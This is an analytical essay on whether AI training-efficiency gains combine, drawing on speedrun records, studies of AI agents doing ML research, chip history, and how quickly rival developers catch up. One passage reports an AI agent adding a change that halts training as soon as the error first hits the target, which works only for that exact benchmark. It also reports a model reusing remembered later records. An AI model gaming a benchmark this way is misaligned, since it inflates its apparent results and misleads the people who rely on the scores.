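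The speedrun's history contains hints of interactions, because contestants sometimes undid one another's work. One record saved 0.7% by adding "partitioned hyperconnections", an elaborate way of passing information between layers. Four records later, another saved 0.8% by replacing them with something simpler. Another record saved 2.5% by making the model use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them. Two records after that, contestants saved 2.4% with several changes, including splitting the table in two again for the last third of training. The list includes all four gains. The gains on the list multiply to the correct total, but the latest program no longer contains all the improvements that produced them.

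Even the total is slightly inexact. Servers differ a little in speed, so a contestant reruns the previous record alongside the new version, and the contest's maintainer subtracts the difference between the two runs from the official time. In one example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's rerun of it took 86.74. The new version took 86.22, which was slower than the official record, yet the official time fell to 85.58. Errors in these differences carry forward into every later official time. Running the oldest and newest programs on the same server would be an easy way to check the total.

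The list also leaves out the ideas that failed. For a July 2026 study, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One went through about 30 saved ideas in three days over Christmas and got one record from them. Nobody knows how many of the other ideas failed only because they overlapped with improvements already in place.

METR provides indirect evidence on this. It estimates that since January 2025, each 1% speedup has taken roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, and that this stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If ideas had been getting much scarcer or overlapping much more, each 1% should have become more expensive. METR was surprised by this result and stresses that the estimate is uncertain because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's guesses about how long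 each change took. The contestants said that their tools and intuition improved while the remaining ideas got harder to find, and these two trends may have canceled out.

Before January 2025, a 1% speedup cost only about $200 because other people had already done the research. METR estimates that inventing an improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as importing an existing one. Ready-made ideas became scarcer, but this isn't a sign that the improvements overlapped.

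### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's "autoresearch" experiment of March 2026 built up its 20 improvements in the same way, except that an AI agent searched for them. The agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot project, and kept the changes that lowered the prediction error. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, the changes were "additive" and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time nanochat needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and a second round brought it down to 1.65.

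These rounds gave gains of 1.12× and 1.09×. At the end of January, nanochat still needed 3.04 hours and had already borrowed many improvements from the speedrun (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2026). Other changes had therefore given 1.5× in the weeks before the agent's 20 changes went in. The agent started from a system that an expert had already tuned with some care, which left less to find than a poorly tuned system would have. Kahn reported that Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told his followers that autoresearch had improved one of the company's internal models by 19% in 37 experiments overnight.

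The word "additive" can mislead here. Each change the agent kept had improved a program that already contained the earlier ones, so the changes are compatible, but they need not be independent. If the agent had found them in another order, some might have given larger gains, and others might have failed the test and been dropped. The coupon comparison in gu-log, where twenty discounts all apply to the same purchase, fits compatibility but goes beyond what the experiment showed.

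The 20 changes were not tested separately, so the experiment can't show what share of their individual gains remains when they are combined. A simpler way to check whether the changes are independent would be to apply them in several random orders and measure how much the gain from each one varies.

The 11% gain on the larger model is the most convincing part of the result, because the agent had not used that model during its search. The figure is therefore a fresh measurement of all 20 changes together. A qualifying run also has to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a broad measure that covers 22 tests. A guide to the project hosted by Mintlify gives the threshold as 0.256525. Changes that only fitted the quirks of one small model would probably not have still helped with both a larger model and a different target. However, the total doesn't show how evenly the gain was spread, and five of the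 20 changes could have supplied most of it.

### The objection that it was only tuning

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older techniques that search automatically for good designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that the older searches were useless by comparison, because his agent was a language model that could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. The second round gave some support to both sides. Karpathy acknowledged that it produced a good deal of tuning, but it also produced new code, including a "smear gate", which mixes a little of each token's representation into the next one, and a "backout" connection between layers.

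The agent took both features from the speedrun, where he had told it to look for inspiration, and did real engineering to fit them to a different program. In Brunborg's list, smearing saved 0.7%, and the record that introduced backout, which also included some tuning, saved 3.6%.

Whether gains come from tuning or from new methods affects how long they can continue. A setting such as the learning rate has a best value for a given system, and once an agent has found it, searching further on that setting gives nothing. Twenty rounds of tuning on a fixed design should therefore bring smaller and smaller gains. A new method can make more tuning worthwhile, because the best settings usually shift when the design changes. Keeping tuned settings secret gives a developer little protection, because a rival with similar agents can run the search on its own system.

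### Lucky gains among many trials

An agent that tries 700 changes will find some that look good by chance. Suppose none of the 700 has any effect, and the agent keeps each change that beats the current system by at least two standard deviations of the random variation in such comparisons. About 2.3% of the trials would pass, giving about 16 false improvements. Chance alone can't explain Karpathy's overall result, given the results on the larger model, but a few of the 20 changes could have no effect.

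Luck also inflates the measured gains from real improvements. A change that truly saves 0.5% is more likely to pass when random variation favors it, so gains measured at acceptance are too high on average. When the full set of changes then saves less than the individual gains multiplied together would predict, the shortfall looks exactly like overlap between the changes.

In its July study, METR started six AI models from the speedrun's 78th record, gave them up to four servers of eight chips each, and let them spend as much as $10,000 per run over five days. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

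For those two models, METR also lists the main changes with a gain for each, estimated from scores during the run. The gains add up to about 1.7% for GPT-5.5 and about 2% for Opus 4.8. The confirmed totals are 0.6 and 0.77 times these sums. Lucky measurements are a likelier reason for the shortfall than overlap between the changes, because the listed gains appear to come from successive steps, and such gains should add up to the total however much the changes overlap. Researchers who claim to find overlap among small, automatically discovered improvements first have to rule out lucky measurements, by repeating the separate tests as carefully as the joint one. METR ran each promising program more than 40 times.

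A maintainer of the speedrun then reviewed the agents' changes. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected a change that stopped training at the first check where the error reached 3.28, which works only for this exact target. He thought the best change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips. He described the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought such changes less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced around 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings.

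METR estimates that if people spend $2,500 to find each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8 is a better buy than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because it would be $120 if people spend $1,000 for each 1% and $14,400 if they spend $10,000. METR thinks its setup made the agents waste money on experiments.

### A faster kernel inside a large training run

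Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, sped up the training of a leading model rather than a small test system. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of the programs it improved was a kernel, a low-level program for an AI chip, used to train Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

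AlphaEvolve made the kernel 1.23× as fast, which cut the kernel's own running time by 19% and the whole training run by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken about 5.3% of the training time before the change, and it takes about 4.4% now. A second 23% speedup would save a further 0.8% of the run, and a third would save 0.7%. Even if AlphaEvolve made the kernel instantaneous, training would be only 1.05× as fast as it is today.

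That ceiling follows from Amdahl's law and applies only to this kernel. If AlphaEvolve had achieved the same 23% speedup in twenty parts that each took 5% of the time, the whole run would be 1.23× faster. One percent of a very expensive training run is a lot of money, but it amounts to a lead over rivals of less than three days at a growth rate of 4× a year.

### Agents that combine, prune and reuse

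The largest public experiments on AI agents doing this kind of research come from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research. It used a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, and compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps. An optimizer that needs fewer steps may use more computation in each one, so these gains don't translate directly into compute-equivalent gains.

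In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps and the GPT-5.5 agent in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The company concluded that the agents were very good at tuning and at stacking known methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

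The agents also paid little attention to how the parts of their systems interacted, adding components and seldom trying to remove any. When Prime Intellect had them remove each component in turn from Opus's best system and retune some of the settings, they saved about 20 more steps because several components were making the system worse. Those components may have helped when the agent adopted them and become harmful later, or they may only have seemed to help by chance. Either way, a list of accepted gains would have included them.

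The two finished systems also show signs that the methods overlap. Both used Contra-Muon and a method called SOAP. GPT-5.5's system also used Soft-Muon and a simplified form of NorMuon, two other variations on Muon. Opus's system had those two switched off and still needed 20 fewer steps. This would be expected if several of the methods fix the same weakness, but the systems differ in many settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

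Poor tuning could make good ideas look redundant. The agents often tried a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, got a poor result and dropped it. Prime Intellect suspects that some of the abandoned methods deserved more testing. An automated search that skips retuning will favor changes that suit the existing settings, and its record of failures will make it look as if fewer improvements remain than actually do.

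Stronger models handled these problems better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. Each run started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human entry. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached 2,930. The exact ranking partly reflects luck, because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day and the company continued only the most promising runs.

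Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the best ones differed in how they tested them. After each addition, they retested every part of the system and dropped whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalization step made them useless, a clear case of overlap. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had earlier tried to tune without success, and tuning it under the new design produced a record. Once Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps, a little over 1%.

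The same short search found overlap, dependence on earlier changes, and improvements that work only in combination. A search that added one change at a time without rechecking earlier ones would have kept the two useless mechanisms and missed the pairs. If agents at leading companies work as Fable 5 did, they should lose less to overlap than older agents would, and the share of the gains they keep will depend partly on how much computing they use for rechecking.

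None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect was surprised and could not tell whether the cause was the contest or a limit of the models. Lack of access to papers is not enough to explain the result, because the company had found in earlier trials that agents were slightly more creative without that access. Prime Intellect also cites a related test by Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

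It is hard to detect when a model is reusing improvements it remembers. In METR's trial runs from an old speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named changes that contestants had made after that record. METR excluded those runs from its results and started again from the 78th record, because none of the models seemed to know about the records that followed it. Earlier agents had trouble even when they were told about an improvement. For *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, researchers in 2025 gave agents the program behind each of 19 records and hints about the next improvement, and the agents still struggled to reproduce it.

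Reused ideas can still produce large gains. In the speedrun, imported methods gave four times the gain of invented ones, and Brunborg's hints are based on counting which words follow which, a technique far older than neural networks. An agent that never invents anything could give its developer a large gain by testing published methods to find which work together. The developer's rivals can read the same papers, though, and the gains will shrink once the agent has tried most of the methods in them.

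## The record of chips and systems software

Engineers were making chips and their software faster long before anyone trained language models. Some improvements became valuable only after earlier ones were in place, while others ran into physical limits.

### One multiplication, tens of thousands of times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argued that transistors cannot get much smaller, so future speedups will have to come mostly from software, algorithms and chip design. Their main example multiplies two matrices (large grids of numbers), the operation that accounts for most of a neural network's computation. According to David Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting a short Python program in C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times faster, and further changes brought the total speedup over the original Python to 62,806 times.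 The changes after the move to C therefore contributed a factor of about 1,340.

University courses teach a version of the example with more steps and slightly different timings:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1× |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5× | 118× |
| Compiler set to optimize | 54.6 | 3.3× | 385× |
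| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× |
| Matrices split into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× |

The table, like a list of speedrun records, cannot show how much the steps depend on one another. If someone applied each step directly to the Python program, the compiler settings would do nothing, because they act on a compiled language such as C. Vector instructions, which process several neighboring numbers at once, would also be unavailable.

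Reordering the loops is possible in Python but would hardly help. The processor fetches memory in blocks of neighboring numbers, and the original loops used numbers 4,096 places apart, which wasted most of each block. In C, the new order saved 978 seconds and made the program 6.5× faster. If it saved as much time in Python, the gain would be only 1.05×, because the Python program spends nearly all its time on other overhead.

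If running the loops in parallel would still give an 18× gain in Python, the separate gains multiply to only about 340×, compared with a joint gain of 53,292×. The retained share is then about 1.9. This estimate is rough, but the improvements clearly reinforce one another.

Some of the gains in the example also overlap. Splitting the matrices into blocks keeps the data in the processor's fast memory, which partly solves the same problem as reordering the loops. Without the reordering, splitting them would probably have given more than its 2.3× speedup. Intel's library of ready-made mathematical routines is 51,497 times faster than the Python program, but a programmer would use it instead of the hand-written version, so the two gains cannot multiply.

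AI developers already use such libraries, so they cannot expect another 50,000× speedup. Compared with Intel's library, the whole series of rewrites gains about 3%. The final program runs at 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so it could run at most 2.4× faster on that machine.

Inefficiencies can multiply in the same way. MIT CSAIL's *Science paper*, a summary from the laboratory where several of the researchers work, describes a program built from twenty layers of reused code, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution. It gives the total loss as about 100×, though 1/0.8²⁰ is about 87. The multiplication is correct if every layer slows down all the work beneath it, but the loss is smaller if each layer handles only part of the work.

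### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

The chipmaker Nvidia reports a gain of about 1,000× in the peak speed of a single chip over a decade. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the H100 can perform 4,000 trillion. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, divided the gain into four factors:

| Source | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
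| Number formats | 16× | From 32 bits per number to 16 and then 8 |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5× | One instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | From the 28-nanometer generation to 5 |
| Sparsity | 2× | The chip skips half the numbers in a model if they are zero |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, which suggests that Dally estimated some of them and assigned the remainder to at least one other. The factors therefore cannot show whether the improvements are independent. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divided the same total differently in its report on the talk, with 4× for number formats and 100× for chip architecture.

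Both figures for number formats have a basis. An 8-bit number has a quarter as many bits as a 32-bit number, so storing or moving it takes about a quarter of the resources. The energy needed for multiplication falls by more. Dally lists 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of almost 16. The speedup from the smaller format depends on whether arithmetic or data movement limits the chip.

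The gain from smaller number formats also depends on the chip's instructions. In Dally's estimates, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its numbers takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5. Halving the energy used for arithmetic would make that instruction just 2% more efficient. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and has about the same overhead, so halving the arithmetic energy makes it 1.65 times as efficient. Smaller number formats therefore help much more in a chip that already has matrix instructions, much as reordering the loops helped more in C than in Python.

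Developers get the full 1,000× only when running finished models in 8-bit arithmetic with half of each model's numbers set to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic without skipped zeros, which is common in training, the H100's peak is about 1,000 trillion operations a second, or roughly 250 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. The H100 also uses a lot of power, at 700 watts compared with 250 watts for one version of its predecessor, the A100 (Shalf 2025, *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*).

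### Which of these gains can happen again

Specialized instructions are close to a one-off gain. In Dally's figures, the instruction overhead is 20 times the arithmetic for a single multiply-and-add but only 16% of it for the newest matrix instruction listed. Removing the remaining overhead would gain at most 1.16×.

Number formats can be halved at most three more times, from 8 bits to 4, 2 and 1. Dally said that simply moving from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously", according to The Next Platform. Rounding to a 4-bit integer can change a value by as much as 33%. Spacing the 16 available values logarithmically cuts the worst error to 9%, so better formats may make the next halving practical.

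Sparsity could bring larger gains if models still work well with more than half their weights set to zero, or if chips also skip zeros in the intermediate results. Dally lists both as future directions but doesn't estimate the gains.

Of the four factors, only the manufacturing process offers a repeatable method, and it contributed 2.5× in ten years, or about 10% a year. Together, the four factors doubled performance every year. To keep up that pace, engineers would need new one-off gains as large as the old ones. Dally made a similar point in the talk. Nvidia's own account, Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, paraphrases him as saying that each new processor needs "fresh ingredients". In the past, engineers had relied mainly on smaller transistors.

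Software improvements have also kept making existing chips faster. Dally reports that software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training tasks in two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results. If both figures come from the same task, the new chip contributed about 2.7× on top of the software gains.

### Designs with many linked parts

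Improvements are harder to find when changing one part of a design affects others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; published in *PNAS* in 2011) models this mathematically. It treats a technology as a set of parts whose costs add up. In the model, an engineer picks a part at random and changes it, which gives that part and every part that depends on it a new random cost. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

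Suppose each part currently costs 0.1 and a new design is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. For a part that affects no others, the chance of finding a cheaper design is 10%. If changing a part also changes a second one, the change saves money only if their new costs total less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2, or 2%. With three linked parts, the probability is 0.3³/6, or 0.45%. The chances fall because a good new design for one part often makes the others worse.

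The gap widens as the technology improves. Once each part costs 0.01, the chance of success is 1% for a single part but only 0.02% for a linked pair. In the long run, the model gives

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. In the example γ is 1, so doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% when parts are separate, 29% when each change affects two parts and 16% when it affects four.

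In real designs, some parts have more links than others. A part can improve whenever an engineer changes any part that affects it, and a change is most likely to succeed when it affects the fewest other parts. The slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, progress comes in rare, large jumps.

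Even without links between parts, progress in the model slows because successful changes become rarer. Each one still halves a part's cost on average, however cheap the part already is. In the growth-advantage formula, k, the number of improvements found each year, falls while the typical gain m and the retained share s stay the same. Links make k fall faster.

McNerney and colleagues accept that real engineers use their knowledge of earlier designs and can change which parts are linked. The random search they model is closer to an AI agent trying hundreds of settings than to an experienced engineer redesigning a system. A developer could also speed up its progress by separating parts of its training system, so that researchers can change one without retuning the rest.

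In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the prediction on 27 technologies that improved by 3% to 65% a year. They estimated how strongly a technology's parts interact by counting six words in its patents, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often signal one part causing trouble for another. Technologies whose patents had fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Word counts are an indirect measure, and patents in different fields may describe similar problems differently.

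Basnet and Magee also cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why chips have so few of these interactions. Chips process information at low power, so designers can electrically isolate one component from the next. In a machine that transmits a lot of power, components have to match one another to work efficiently, and side effects such as heat are harder to contain.

### The research behind Moore's law

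The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort in the semiconductor industry rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Other ways of counting the industry's relevant spending gave increases from 8-fold to 26-fold.

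Each researcher therefore produced much less growth than before, but this is not evidence that improvements stack poorly, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises performance by a constant percentage. Ideas therefore stack by definition. If the gains from two real inventions overlapped, the pair would count as fewer than two ideas. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

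Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that exponential growth is an odd standard, since a recent doubling adds far more transistors than one in the 1970s did. That is true, but a company's lead is a ratio, so doubling it takes the same proportional improvement however large the starting number is.

The same data show that chip research remained productive. Dividing the growth rate of transistor counts by that of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do for AI, gives 35/6.8, or returns of about 5. This means that each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of transistor counts. Alternative measures of effort give returns between 4.6 and 7.3, far above the published estimates of around 1 for AI efficiency. Rapid growth can continue even when ideas get much harder to find, provided research effort keeps rising.

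### How much has systems work added to AI training?

In early 2026, participants in an online debate about algorithmic progress disagreed over how much systems work contributes. Such work includes faster kernels, smaller number formats and better ways of dividing a training run among chips. One side accepted that it could yield an efficiency gain of up to 20× on a given set of chips, starting from a hasty first version of the software. That side thought that perhaps 3× would still be available after months of work, and that such gains must eventually reach a limit.

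A critic replied that the right figure was closer to 2×, because large training runs have long used about the same share of their chips' peak speed:

| Training system or model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,000 graphics chips | 55% |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

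Utilization is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second divided by the most it could perform. The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest. But utilization doesn't capture some of the largest systems gains, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit. Suppose a training run achieves 400 trillion in 16-bit and 700 trillion after its developer switches to 8-bit. The run is 1.75 times as fast, yet utilization has fallen from 40% to 35%.

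The Llama 4 figure is an exception, since it compares the speed achieved with the 16-bit peak, so any gain from 8-bit arithmetic should raise it. But at 39%, it is no higher than the figure for Llama 3.1. This partly supports the critic. In a cluster twice as large, coordinating the chips may have used up whatever time the 8-bit arithmetic saved.

Steady utilization can also hide a lot of progress. Suppose a training step on a V100 takes 100 seconds, of which 30 are arithmetic at full speed and 70 are spent waiting for data. The H100's 16-bit peak is eight times as high, so the arithmetic would take 3.75 seconds. If the waiting stayed the same, utilization would fall to 5%. To reach 40%, engineers have to cut the waiting by a factor of more than 12, to 5.6 seconds, which shortens the whole step to 9.4 seconds. Some of that reduction comes from faster memory and connections and some from software,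 but utilization rises only from 30% to 40%.

The critic's other point was in effect Amdahl's law. FlashAttention can triple the speed of attention, but if attention takes 30% of a training run, the run becomes only 1.25 times as fast.

The two estimates mostly measure different things. The 20× compares good software with poor software on the same chips, while the 2× compares how fully developers used different chips in different years. Using either in a calculation of effective compute can count a gain twice. If a forecaster measures physical computation by the operations a training run performed, that number already includes higher utilization. If the forecaster uses the chips' peak speeds, those already include the gain from smaller number formats, and adding it as a software improvement would count it again.

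Higher utilization can give a leading developer only a limited advantage. A developer that reached 55% while its rivals stayed at 39% would get 1.4 times as much training from the same chips. Even at 100%, it would get only 2.6 times as much.

### Designing chips and software together

The scope for joint design is larger. Dally describes an experimental 4-bit chip that gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that a few very large values do not reduce the precision of the rest. The chip performs up to 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and loses almost no accuracy on BERT, a language model from 2018. The scaling circuits use less than 1% of the energy.

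The tenfold gain overstates what a full-size product would achieve. The test chip is tiny, and it reaches that efficiency only with half of its input numbers set to zero and at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly. The chip is still a good example of improvements that depend on each other. Four-bit circuits are of little use if the model becomes inaccurate, and the scaling method saves little energy on a chip without four-bit circuits.

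Shalf, who heads the computer science department at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, expects supercomputers to need more of this kind of design. Smaller transistors use less energy, but wires do not become more efficient as they shrink, so moving data now often uses more energy than computing with it. He proposes building chips around the structure of particular scientific problems. His talk gives a reasonable physical argument for this but includes no measured speedup from a finished machine.

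Leiserson and colleagues likewise expected future gains to require "concurrent changes across other levels of the stack". They thought this would be easier when one organization controls a large component, because it can accept a loss in one place for a larger gain elsewhere. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up its own training software and also designs its own AI chips, so it can change both at once. A rival that copies only the software may gain little from it on different chips, and designing and manufacturing new chips takes far longer than writing new code.

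## How quickly rivals obtain the same improvements

A private improvement gives its owner a lead only until rivals use it too. Outsiders can't observe when that happens, because developers rarely reveal their methods. Researchers instead estimate how long ago the leading companies released a model as good as a follower's current best. In 2026, most of these estimates were between four and eight months.

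### One model, six gaps

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several groups matched it with an older closed model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested mathematics, science, programming and computer security in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only computer security in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of the longer jobs that people now give to AI agents. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a published index that combines many tests.

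| Who measured | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Combined index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

Much of the disagreement about how far rivals lag comes from the choice of test. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it estimated a gap of about eight months, while DeepSeek's own test results implied about two. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. By those estimates, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. The two models scored almost the same on mathematics, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in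 another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. *How far behind are open models* pooled 17 tests and also found open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Private tests are the better guide because developers can train for public ones.

Epoch AI's average gap of four months, for January to May 2026, also depends on a lenient rule, which treats each day's best open model as equal to an older closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the average gap is six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent gaps of 6 to 7 months for computer security (October 2026) and about 7 months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly (September). Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average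 of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's average rose from 3 months to 4. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each era halves from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. However, GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests and took 6 months to match. If GPT-5.2 is used in place of Opus 4.5, the time fell by much less than half.

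In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular chatbot ranking (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). That month, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found K3 well below the latest leading models in computer security. In late November, Ahmed (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

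All these figures measure past lags. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is what a lead in months means in a forecast. Suppose the leader's effective compute has grown 4× a year and a follower is six months behind, so the leader has twice as much. The follower will reach the leader's present level in six months if its effective compute also grows 4× a year, but will need a full year if it grows only 2× a year.

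### Why a gap in performance is weak evidence about methods

A gap in performance between AI developers reflects differences in computing power as well as methods, and the developers that are behind often have far less computing power. Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

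A follower with exactly the leader's methods but a tenth of its computing power would trail by about ten months if the field's effective compute grew 15× a year, and by about seven months if it grew 50× a year. A shortage of chips could therefore account for the whole measured gap, even if every improvement spread instantly.

One pair of models in Epoch AI's data fits this reading, because the later model trailed in performance but showed no sign of trailing in efficiency. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh as much training computation, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, Ho's best guess, six months of ordinary progress explains about a threefold saving. The remaining factor of nearly four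 must have another explanation, such as Moonshot's own discoveries, training on other models' outputs, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

Release dates can make the diffusion lag look shorter than it is. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Suppose a leader uses a new method in a three-month training run, then tests the model for four months before releasing it. A rival releases an equally good model five months after the leader does, following a three-month run and one month of testing. The releases are five months apart, but the rival started using the method eight months after the leader did.

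Ho points out that even a company that understood a competitor's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

If the measured gaps were the time rivals take to obtain each improvement, leads would be small. A leader that finds 12 improvements a year, each worth 5% and all fully stacking, would stay 1.22× ahead if rivals lagged by four months and 1.48× ahead if they lagged by eight. But the lag for a particular improvement depends on how rivals learn of it.

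### Papers, people and products

Publication is the fastest way for improvements to reach rivals, whichever developer made them. DeepSeek published both GRPO, a procedure for training models to reason, and a way to reduce the memory that attention needs, so any competitor could adopt them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

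Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some of it spreads earlier through gossip. Ho gives the example of researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French developer with less computing power. He thinks people also move the other way, because the richest laboratories pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. A leader may therefore gain as many improvements through hiring as it loses when researchers leave.

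Rivals can learn what is possible from a released product. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length improves its performance, and several companies had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less computation. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners ran after the first had done it. But a product reveals little about how efficiently its developer trained it. Users can see that a model reasons before it answers, but they can't tell from its answers that the developer sped up a kernel by 23% or found a better learning-rate schedule. Small efficiency gains, the kind AI agents find most often, are probably the hardest to infer from a product.

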